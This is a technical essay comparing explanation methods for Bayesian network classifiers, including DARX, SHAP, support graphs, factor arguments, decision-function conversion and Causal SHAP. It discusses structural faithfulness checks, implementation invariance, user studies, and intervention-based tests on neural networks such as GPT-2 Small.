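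The two versions differ in the "play outside" chain with three features. For low wind, medium temperature and low pressure, the monotonic version keeps four of the five links. Low pressure supports rain and rain supports staying in, while wind and temperature oppose staying in. The averaged version adds the fifth link, from temperature to rain, as an attack.

Rago and colleagues also state that every critical influence is a monotonic support. This is true if the second variable has two values, but it can fail with three. Suppose the three values have probabilities 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and the only possible change to an input makes them 0.45, 0.55 and 0. The prediction changes, so the link is critical, but the originally predicted value becomes more probable.

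Their figures for the averaged version also help explain why the results of the 2020 and 2023 experiments differ. On the German credit data, the averaged version keeps every link, so the 48.4% of links without a valid sign must fail the sign check, yet Rago and colleagues report violations of only 18.5%. They probably counted each change of value separately, so a link with nine alternative values, two of which break the rule, added two violations out of nine. The 2023 experiment counted the whole link as a failure. This difference in counting would also explain why the 2020 violation rates for LIME and SHAP on the Child network are so much lower than the 2023 rates.

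### DARX

Alongside the three checks, Albini and colleagues proposed a method called DARX (dialectically accurate relational explanation). It keeps a link in the structural description only if the link passes the sign check, and labels it positive or negative accordingly. The table shows how the explanation is derived for the all-+ case of the finance chain and adds the 2020 counterfactual labels for comparison. The predicted values, c = + and e = +, both start with a probability of 0.60.

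| Link | Probability after changing the first variable to − | DARX | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| d → c | 0.60 | left out | potential |
| h → c | 1 | negative | left out |
| n → c | 0.35 | positive | critical |
| s → e | 1 | negative | left out |
| c → e | 0 | positive | critical |

The bad news supports a drop in consumer confidence, the healthy housing market opposes it, and the currency devaluation no longer appears. The drop in confidence supports the external event, and the rising share price opposes it.

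The explanation passes all three checks, since any reason that passes the sign check also passes the relevance check.

The explanation can change with the input. If s and d are + while h and n are −, the classifier again predicts c = + with a probability of 0.60. Changing d now lowers this probability to 0.35, so d is a positive reason. Changing h also lowers it to 0.35, so h is now a positive reason too. Changing n raises it to 1, so n is now a negative reason.

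DARX is close to the monotonic version of the 2020 recipe, but it starts from the full structural description. In a network like the infection example, it can therefore include parents and co-parents of the class, which reversed arcs leave out. Its definition also does not require a variable to be connected to the class being explained. Under a literal reading, the DARX for one class in a chain of 13 would list the valid links into all 13 classes. The 2020 recipe prevents this by requiring a connection, but removing one link can then also remove everything behind it. If each link independently had an 80% chance of passing, a path of three links would remain intact only about half of the time.

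### What the strict condition costs

An empty explanation also passes every check, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that DARX shows the user any particular amount. In the 2020 experiments, the monotonic version kept about 16% of the links on the Emotions data, compared with about 81% for the averaged version.

The way Rago and colleagues prepared the Emotions data explains most of this. They split each of the 72 features into nine ranges with equal numbers of cases. Each class is binary and its classifier is naive Bayes, so at most two of a feature's nine ranges can pass the sign check. On average, at most about 22% (2/9) of the links from features could therefore have been kept. Using fewer ranges would have produced longer explanations, though it might have made the classifier less accurate.

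DARX explanations would probably also be short for the HELOC loan data, because about 78% of SDA-SHAP's reasons there fail the sign check. DARX could include one of those links only if the link passes the check with the opposite sign.

A user also can't tell why a link is missing. In the finance chain, d is missing because changing it makes no difference, but in the "play outside" chain, temperature is missing as a reason for rain even though changing it to high would make rain more probable. An obvious remedy would be to add a third kind of link, shown without a sign, for links that pass the relevance check but not the sign check. The user would then know that temperature matters but that its effect has no single direction.

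These methods also provide no scores, which is easier to fix. Rago and colleagues suggest using the difference between the actual probability and the weighted average over the alternative values. For a binary variable, this is the change in the probability with its sign reversed. In the finance chain, the scores would be −0.40 for h → c, 0.25 for n → c, −0.40 for s → e and 0.60 for c → e. Unlike SHAP scores, they would not add up to a meaningful total, but each would have a clear meaning.

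The methods are fast. DARX needs one extra prediction for each alternative value of the first variable in each link, or five in total for the finance chain. For the Child network, Rago and colleagues needed fewer than 60 predictions for a monotonic explanation, while LIME uses 5,000 by default. The slowest classifier in their tests took 40 milliseconds per prediction. At that speed, 60 predictions take 2.4 seconds and 5,000 take more than three minutes. The result is also the same every time because the method uses no random samples.

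### Support graphs

Researchers were already tracing the reasoning in Bayesian networks before these methods appeared, mostly for networks in which many variables are unobserved. (Other work explains the observations themselves: Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2008), in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, look for their causes in the world.)

*A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks* (Timmer, Meyer and colleagues, 2016) uses a small criminal case as an example. A suspect may have a motive, which makes the crime more likely, and a psychological report gives evidence about the motive. A DNA match is certain if the suspect committed the crime or has an identical twin, and almost impossible otherwise.

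Their method first builds a support graph for the variable of interest, here the crime. The graph shows which variables can support conclusions about which others, and it doesn't depend on the evidence. The method then uses the graph to build arguments from the observations. In the example, the psychological report supports the conclusion that the suspect had a motive, and the motive and the DNA match together support the conclusion that the suspect committed the crime. The report therefore appears as indirect evidence, and the user can dispute the intermediate conclusion about the motive.

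The structural description has a similar purpose to a support graph, but it does not depend on which variable one wants to explain, and only a support graph can contain the same variable several times. Albini and colleagues say they use the structural description to verify explanations, not to build them, although DARX does build explanations from it. Timmer and colleagues restrict their method to binary variables because they measure the strength of an argument by a likelihood ratio, which compares two hypotheses. In *Explaining legal Bayesian networks using support graphs*, Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2015) tried support graphs on a legal network from the literature and judged that the graph captured the possible arguments adequately.

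### Factor arguments

Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, object that a support graph does not separate the effects of the premises in a step. In the criminal case, the motive and the DNA match appear together as grounds for the same conclusion. With the network's probabilities, however, the DNA match multiplies the odds of guilt by about 100, and the psychological report by only about 4. The probability of guilt rises from 3% to 78% with the match alone, and to 94% with both.

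A factor argument is a set of paths along which evidence flows from observed variables to the target. Each step passes through one of the network's probability tables. To measure the effect of a step, the method weights the table's entries by what the earlier steps imply, adds them up for each value of the next variable, and divides by the same sums without the weights. The method then ranks the arguments by strength and puts them into words. The earlier paper *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) introduced independent arguments and used them to approximate message passing, a standard way of computing probabilities in a network.

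Two paths become separate arguments if their joint effect is close to the product of their separate effects. In the criminal case, the psychological report and the DNA match are linked to the crime through different tables and their effects multiply, so the user would see two arguments.

Sevilla and colleagues show the opposite situation with the Asia network. The target is lung cancer, and the observations are an abnormal X-ray and the absence of tuberculosis. The network has an intermediate variable for "tuberculosis or cancer". In the first step of the explanation, the abnormal X-ray makes this variable much more likely to be true. In the second, this and the absence of tuberculosis together make lung cancer much more likely. The two observations belong in one argument because the absence of tuberculosis changes the probability of lung cancer only when there is evidence that the patient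 has one of the two diseases.

In this network, tuberculosis and lung cancer share a child variable. The pair (tuberculosis, lung cancer) alone could suggest that not having tuberculosis is a risk factor for cancer. A factor argument avoids this by naming the shared child.

The measured strengths are less dependable. Sevilla and colleagues call the formula for a step's strength purely heuristic, though they find that it approximates message passing in practice. In the criminal case, their formula gives the psychological report a factor of about 2.2, whereas exact inference gives 4.1. The formula in effect treats a motive as equally likely to be present or absent, but the network gives a motive a prior probability of only 5%.

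Factor arguments also describe inference in the full network, which a classifier may not perform. In the "play outside" example, a factor argument from wind to rain would be correct for the network but wrong for the chain, which predicts rain without using wind.

### Evidence from users

Albini and colleagues tested whether people's expectations agree with the sign check. They recruited 72 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 40 of whom passed the attention checks. Each participant answered six questions about the Shuttle classifier. Each question showed a DARX as a diagram, with green arrows for positive reasons and red arrows for negative ones, and asked how adding one more reason would change the probability of the prediction. Participants mostly expected a positive reason to raise the probability and a negative reason to lower it, which matches the sign check. Those who answered more consistently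 were more likely to give these answers.

This is weak support for the sign check. A green arrow with a plus sign suggests an increase no matter which explanation method produced it, so the study may have measured little more than whether people understood the diagram. The study did not compare DARX with LIME or SHAP, or accurate signs with inaccurate ones.

It did not test the structural check either. The Shuttle classifier is naive Bayes, so any explanation of it that pairs features with the class would pass the check. Albini and colleagues leave that test to future work because it would need participants who can understand the model's structure.

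A later study suggests that such participants may not be hard to find. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025), in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*, recruited 124 people, most of whom had little experience with Bayesian networks. After a short introduction, half answered all five quiz questions correctly, and about 85% understood that evidence can also change probabilities against the direction of an arrow. Babakov and colleagues excluded people who scored below four, finished too quickly or gave unusable answers, which left 88.

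Each participant saw one of two cases from a simplified version of the Insurance network. In one case, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical costs were about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. Participants first rated the bare prediction, then read and rated two factor arguments. Most found the bare prediction clear but still wanted an explanation. Most agreed that the arguments helped them understand the prediction and increased their trust in it.

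The comments were more critical than the ratings. Some participants asked why a path included some facts and not others. Some were confused because the text described the effect of a single path, for example as weak, while the diagram showed the much larger change from all the evidence combined. The separation that Sevilla and colleagues wanted therefore creates a new problem unless the diagram also shows the probabilities step by step.

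The ratings do not show that the explanations improved anyone's judgement. Participants all saw the bare prediction first and rated different statements once the explanation appeared, so the two sets of ratings are not directly comparable. The study also did not include a misleading explanation, which participants might have liked just as much. In the 2024 evaluation, Sevilla and colleagues compared two methods, and users found factor arguments significantly more useful than the alternative. According to Babakov and colleagues, its 25 participants worked in computer science and engineering, and it also measured opinions.

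A better experiment would use the finance chain. One group would see the flat reason (n, e), and another would see the links (n, c) and (c, e). Both groups would then learn that consumer confidence has not dropped after all, and say whether the news cycle still affects the prediction for e, which it does not. A better score in the second group would be direct evidence that structural accuracy helps users.

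## Whether internal structure should be the standard

Three of the four reasons SHAP gives for the external event fail the structural check if a chain of two classifiers makes the prediction, but all four pass if a single sixteen-row table makes it. The chain and the table give the same predictions and probabilities for every input. If an explanation only has to account for a model's outputs, the differing results are a fault in the check.

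### The argument from identical outputs

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this view into a requirement for attribution methods. Their axiom of implementation invariance requires identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks, meaning networks whose outputs are equal for all inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states more formally that attributions may depend only on the mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs.

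An objection to the structural check follows in five steps:

1. An explanation of a prediction divides the credit for the output among the inputs.
2. The credit an input deserves depends only on which outputs the model gives for which inputs.
3. Two models with the same output for every input therefore deserve the same explanation.
4. The structural check can accept an explanation for one of these models and reject the same explanation for the other.
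5. The check therefore measures something other than the quality of the explanation.

Sundararajan and colleagues support the first two steps by noting that attribution ordinarily means assigning blame or credit for the output to the inputs, a definition that does not refer to implementation. They add that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so training from different starting points can produce different parameter values for the same function. They argue that explanations should not depend on which values result. *Explaining Explanations* (2020) likewise warns that without the axiom, scores may reflect unimportant details of a model's structure.

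SHAP satisfies the axiom because it uses only the model's outputs, so its scores are the same for the chain and the table. DARX, the method that keeps only links that pass the sign check, violates the axiom. In the all-+ case, DARX explains the table's prediction of e by a positive reason from n and a negative one from s. For the chain, it replaces the reason from n with one from c.

No attribution method could meet every requirement here. The two structural descriptions share only one link into e, the one from s, so a method that explains both classifiers the same way and passes the check for both can mention only s. It would have to omit n, the only feature that reverses the prediction when changed alone.

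Even if one accepts implementation invariance, a model's function does not determine a unique explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, their own method, integrated gradients, gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley rule gives each input half. Both methods satisfy the axiom, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between them somewhat subjective.

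#### One class or several

With a single class, the structural check already satisfies implementation invariance if every combination of feature values is possible and the description lists exactly the features the class probability depends on. One can find those features from the outputs alone. Suppose someone replaced the infection network with a table of infection probabilities for all 32 combinations of its five features. Crowded housing would have a column in the table, but changing its value would never change the probability, so the description would still contain only exposure, fever and vaccination.

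A description can break this rule by listing too much, for example by including features that a decision tree receives but never uses. This is a good reason to look inside the tree where possible, but the check is still worth keeping.

In all sixteen rows of the table for the finance example, s and the predicted value of c together determine the probability of e = +, and so do s, d, h and n. Neither set is sufficient if any member is removed. This is another case of a variable with two Markov boundaries, because d, h and n completely determine the predicted value of c. The outputs are compatible with both sets, so which one the classifier uses depends only on its implementation.

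The objection therefore matters mainly for classifiers with several classes, and for these its first step is open to doubt. Under Albini and colleagues' definition, one class can be a reason for another. Anyone who accepts "the drop in consumer confidence is a reason for the external event" as part of an explanation has already rejected the idea that explanations only divide credit among the inputs.

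### Whether debugging needs the structure

Albini and colleagues call implementation invariance "partly questionable". They argue that internal differences may be useful to know about, for example in debugging, and that two different classifiers with exactly the same outputs are unlikely in practice. If the only difference is that one classifier uses irrelevant features, they would leave that case to relevance criteria.

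The remark about practice is weak, because anyone can turn a chain into a table with the same outputs, and some explanation methods deliberately do much the same. The point about debugging is stronger, and we can test it with the finance example.

Suppose that e = + turns out to be wrong in the all-+ case. In the table, an analyst can correct one row and leave the other fifteen alone. In the chain, there are two places to make the repair:

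- If consumer confidence had not in fact dropped, the first classifier made the mistake. Lowering its probability of c = + below one half for this combination of d, h and n changes the prediction for e in two of the sixteen cases, one for each value of s.
- If confidence had dropped, the second classifier made the mistake. Lowering its probability of e = + below one half for s = + and c = + changes the prediction in five cases, because five combinations of d, h and n lead to c = +.

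So the same error needs different repairs, with different side effects, in two classifiers that had identical outputs before the repairs. With an explanation that includes the link from c to e, the analyst knows where to look for the cause of the error.

Lžičař (2026), in *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, measures such differences by counting the independent small changes to its predictions that an implementation allows. For example, a program might add two whole numbers from 0 to 4 and keep the remainder after division by 5. A lookup table stores separate probabilities for each of the 25 pairs. Each pair has five possible answers whose probabilities must add up to 1, so four can vary freely, and the table allows 100 independent changes. A program that applies one shared rule to every pair allows only four. The two programs can give the same probabilities for every pair until someone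 changes a part.

The same kind of count for the probability of e is 16 in the finance table and four in the chain. The chain's four are the entries of its second classifier, because a small change to the first classifier does not alter the value it passes to the second.

Lžičař also trained neural networks on the addition task. An unrestricted network and a network built around the shared rule were both always right, but the first allowed 100 independent changes, as a lookup table does, and the second allowed four. When Lžičař considered only changes that respect the shared rule, the count for the unrestricted network was also four. Untrained networks gave the same counts, so the counts can't be used to tell what a network has learned. They depend on which changes one permits, and that choice has to be based on outside evidence.

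The 2025 paper *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* suggests what such evidence would be. It argues that a system implements a computation only if the causal structure of the computation is an abstraction of the system's own, under some admissible translation. By this standard, a program that looks up sixteen rows does not implement the finance chain, even if its documentation includes a diagram of the chain. One can test for the difference by overriding the predicted value of c. This lowers the probability of e = + from 0.60 to 0 in the chain but does not affect e in the table, where c is just another output. The paper acknowledges that its standard depends on which translations count as admissible, which is contentious, but there is little room for dispute when a chain's software passes c from one function to the next.

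The reply therefore holds for people who can inspect, correct or replace the parts of a classifier. For someone who can only enter values for s, d, h and n, the chain and the table are interchangeable, and the relevance and sign checks are enough.

Debugging is also a better reason to show the links than to reject (n, e). An analyst who knew that the news cycle had reversed the prediction might well start with it, then follow the links to the faulty classifier. Passing the check does not guarantee that an explanation helps with debugging, since one that names only s passes.

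### Explaining the decision function

The opposite approach ignores the classifier's implementation. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) observe that any classifier with yes-or-no decisions defines a function from feature values to decisions, however it computes them. They convert the classifier into an explicit form of this function, which they then explain.

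For naive Bayes, the conversion takes the features one at a time. Fixing the values of some features leaves a smaller naive Bayes classifier over the rest, with a different starting probability for the class. If two of these smaller classifiers make the same decisions for all values of the remaining features, the algorithm merges them. The result is a diagram that always makes the same decisions as the original classifier. To use it, one starts at the top, follows the branch for each feature's value, and ends at "yes" or "no".

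In their university admissions example, the diagram makes it possible to identify the sufficient reasons for a decision. An applicant with work experience, a first application, a passed entrance exam and good grades has a 0.997 probability of admission, and the classifier admits anyone at 0.50 or above. Three combinations of these features are each sufficient for the decision: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and a passed exam; and good grades, a first application and a passed exam.

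The method can also explain a rejection. If an applicant's only strength is good grades, neither passing the exam nor being a first-time applicant would have been enough for admission on its own. Both changes together would have led to admission, with a probability of 0.61.

These guarantees cover every possible case, and neither LIME nor SHAP offers anything comparable. However, the decision function contains no probabilities. It returns "yes" both for an applicant with only work experience and good grades, whose probability is 0.91, and for one with everything except good grades, whose probability is 0.56.

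In the finance example, this loss has an odd result. The decision function for e is

e = + exactly when n = +, or when d = + and h = −.

The share price s does not appear in the decision function because it never changes the decision, even though changing s alone moves the probability of e = + from 0.60 to 1. The function contains the three features that fail the structural check as direct reasons for e and omits s, the only one that passes. In the all-+ case, the only sufficient reason is n = +.

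Consumer confidence is missing too. But one could convert the two classifiers separately. The formula for c would be the same, and the formula for the second classifier would be "e = + exactly when c = +". The explanation would then be that n = + guarantees c = +, which guarantees e = +. Both reasons, (n, c) and (c, e), pass the structural check and come with a guarantee. The two approaches conflict only if one converts the whole chain at once.

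#### More than two classes

*Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* extends the approach to classes with more than two values. For each value, it builds a class formula, a logical formula that is true of exactly the cases the classifier assigns to that value.

In its example, a network diagnoses one of three types of a disease from blood pressure, heart rate and a CT scan. A patient with high blood pressure, a normal heart rate and a positive scan is diagnosed with type 2. High blood pressure and a positive scan alone guarantee this diagnosis. A blood pressure that isn't normal and a heart rate that isn't low also guarantee it, whatever the scan shows.

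The formulas also show that the diagnosis would change if blood pressure were normal, or if the scan were negative and the heart rate low. They can show what would have made the diagnosis type 0 specifically, such as a low heart rate with low or normal blood pressure.

The network also contains two conditions that the disease can cause. They help determine the probabilities, but they are not features and do not appear in any of the formulas. A doctor who wanted to know whether the scan was evidence of one condition or the other would have to consult the network.

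Converting a classifier can also take a long time. Shih and colleagues prove that the task is NP-hard even for naive Bayes, so a method that is fast for every classifier is unlikely. The newer algorithm completed 492 of 554 test problems within four hours each, compared with 166 for the previous one. On a problem with 22 binary features (more than four million possible cases), it took 30 seconds, while the older algorithm took almost seven hours. The newer algorithm assumes that the class has no parents and that the features have no children. The infection network violates this assumption because exposure is a parent of infection. The structural check has no such limits and only requires looking up each pair.

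### What the graph describes

A structural description is knowledge about a classifier, not about the world. The two are easy to confuse, especially when the network has medical labels and somebody wants advice.

In the infection network, take an exposed, unvaccinated patient with a fever. The classifier gives a 0.50 probability of infection. Without the fever, the probability would be

(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 0.01.

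If the classifier predicts infection, fever is therefore a positive reason that passes all three checks. The patient could take paracetamol, bring down the fever and enter the new value. The classifier would then report a probability of infection of about 1%, even though the patient's infection status had not changed. The network treats the absence of fever as evidence against infection, but it is not good evidence when a drug has caused it.

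A reason can also fail the structural check and still be useful advice. In the story behind the network, less crowded housing would reduce exposure and lead to fewer infections, so reducing crowding would be sensible. But the reason (crowded housing, infection) fails the check. Passing the check is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a reason to be useful advice.

This limit also applies to the example Albini and colleagues use to motivate their work, in which a patient tries to lower a blood value because it appeared in an explanation. The patient could learn from an accurate explanation whether a lower value would change the prediction, but not whether it would change the disease.

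Some attribution methods are meant to describe the world. In *Causal Integrated Gradients*, Michiels, Ismail and colleagues (2026) add a causal graph of the features to integrated gradients, so that a feature also gets credit for its effects on other features. They aim to find the genes that regulate others, whereas an ordinary attribution method tends to credit the regulated gene. They show that their method satisfies implementation invariance only under conditions on the causal graph and on the models used to estimate its arrows.

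The method can give different scores for the same model and input if the graph changes. In a small example, a model outputs x₂ and ignores x₁. Both features rise from 0 to 1, and each one-unit increase in x₁ is associated with an increase of 0.8 in x₂. If the graph has an arrow from x₁ to x₂, the method gives x₁ a score of 0.8 and x₂ a score of 0.2. If the arrow points the other way, x₂ gets the whole score of 1. Michiels and colleagues acknowledge that a feature absent from the model can receive credit, and they consider such scores preferable when the goal is to understand the process that generated the data. The 0.8 may well be right for that goal, but it is wrong as a claim about what the model used.

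### Estimated graphs

A Bayesian network learned from data may have arcs that misrepresent the disease, but its graph still correctly shows what the classifier uses, because the learned network is the classifier. Errors in an estimated graph matter when the graph is meant to describe something other than the model.

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, estimate a causal graph from data and use it to adjust the SHAP scores of a separately trained model:

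1. Start with a link between every two variables, and remove a link whenever a statistical test finds its two variables independent given some of the others. Then give the remaining links a direction where the data allow it. This is the PC algorithm.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow by regression, averaging over the graphs that the data cannot tell apart.
3. For each feature, multiply the strengths along every path to the target and add up the paths. The feature's share of the total is its causal weight.
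4. Compute Shapley values, filling in missing features according to the graph, and multiply each feature's score by its weight. Then rescale the scores so that they again add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

The weights depend on the data and not on the model, so a feature with no path to the target gets a score of zero even if the model relies on it heavily.

In Ng and colleagues' artificial data, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Causal SHAP gives coffee a score of zero, while two ordinary versions of SHAP give it 1.8 and 2.0, which the researchers count as errors. But exact marginal SHAP gives zero to any feature that a model ignores, so scores of that size suggest that the trained model did use coffee. If so, the ordinary scores were right about the model, even though Causal SHAP was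 right that coffee doesn't affect cancer risk. Someone checking the model for spurious patterns would want to know that it uses coffee.

The benchmark does not settle this question, because Ng and colleagues took as their ground truth the SHAP scores from an analysis restricted to the causes of cancer, which rewards agreement with the causal graph. They also tested the method on two medical data sets, adding features in order of importance and measuring how well the model predicted. Causal SHAP's area under the ROC curve was 0.8594 on one and 0.6271 on the other, compared with 0.8589 and 0.6263 for the best competitors. These gaps are far smaller than the variation between runs.

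Causal weights also fit badly with the most common Bayesian network classifiers. If Causal SHAP were given a naive Bayes classifier's graph as its causal graph, no feature would have a directed path to the class, so every weight would be zero divided by zero.

#### Graphs for tabular foundation models

*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) drops Causal SHAP's assumption that there are no hidden variables, so its graphs are less definite. An arrow from V to W means that V is a cause of W, possibly through other variables. Other marks stand for a hidden common cause or a relation that the data cannot resolve. A structural check needs a definite list of direct links, which these graphs do not provide.

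The estimated graphs also contain errors. On artificial data, where the true graph is known, combining several incomplete data sets raised the F1 score from about 0.63 to 0.71. F1 combines the share of estimated links that are real with the share of real links that are found. If both shares were 0.71, a check based on the estimated graph would reject 29% of the reasons in an explanation that listed only real links. If errors were independent, all five reasons in a five-reason explanation of this kind would pass only about 18% of the time.

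The choice of variables also affects which direct links appear in the graph. Li and colleagues studied patients with spinal cord injuries in two hospital data sets. When they pooled the patients and used only the variables that both data sets share, the graph had arrows into length of stay from age, albumin and haemoglobin. When they used all of one data set's variables, these arrows almost entirely disappeared, because other variables accounted for the association. Whether (albumin, length of stay) counts as a direct link would therefore depend on what else the hospital recorded.

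Li and colleagues then use the graph to change the behaviour of TabPFN, a pretrained neural network that makes predictions from a table of data without further training. They adjust its attention, the mechanism that determines which columns affect the prediction, to favour the target's causes or Markov boundary. On artificial data whose distribution shifted between training and testing, this raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.011, while a random graph gave no improvement. On the two hospital data sets, a fixed adjustment towards the boundary improved predictions of length of stay in one and made them worse in the other.

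This approach tends to make the model resemble the graph more closely, but the adjusted network can still use any column, so the graph does not describe its structure. Li and colleagues also ran TabPFN on only the 21 of 43 variables in the estimated boundary. No other variable can then influence the prediction through the model's input, even if the boundary is wrong about the patients.

### Neural networks without a given graph

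For most neural networks, nobody has a list of meaningful internal steps, so researchers have to test explanations by intervening on the network. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained simple classifiers to recognise positive film reviews from these features, and applied SHAP and two related methods to the classifiers. Then they changed the features inside the language model and measured the effect on its relative scores for "wonderful" and "awful".

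When the classifier was a small neural network, the three methods' rankings agreed with each other fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80). SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28, and it did not predict their direction. The methods were better at detecting additions than removals. SHAP scored 0.79 at picking out the changed features when the researchers added a clause with a clear sentiment, but only 0.52 when they deleted a sentiment word, where chance is 0.50.

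The result is a reason not to treat agreement between methods as evidence of accuracy. It is less clear that the result counts against SHAP, because SHAP explained the added classifier while the interventions measured the language model. Even a perfectly accurate explanation of the classifier could have failed this test if the two used the features differently. The study also covers only one language model, one layer and one task.

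Lžičař avoids that mismatch by using small transformers compiled from known programs. Two programs for recognising a pair of adjacent symbols gave the same outputs on every possible input. At four intermediate steps, Lžičař removed the two internal directions that the compiler had used and tested which candidate pair of directions could account for the effect. The compiler's pair accounted for it almost exactly on new inputs, while the other named pairs left at least 67% of it unexplained. At the final output, however, 500 random pairs did as well as the compiler's pair. Interventions can therefore confirm a neural network's structure, but only if someone has already proposed that structure, and only at points where the alternatives would behave differently.
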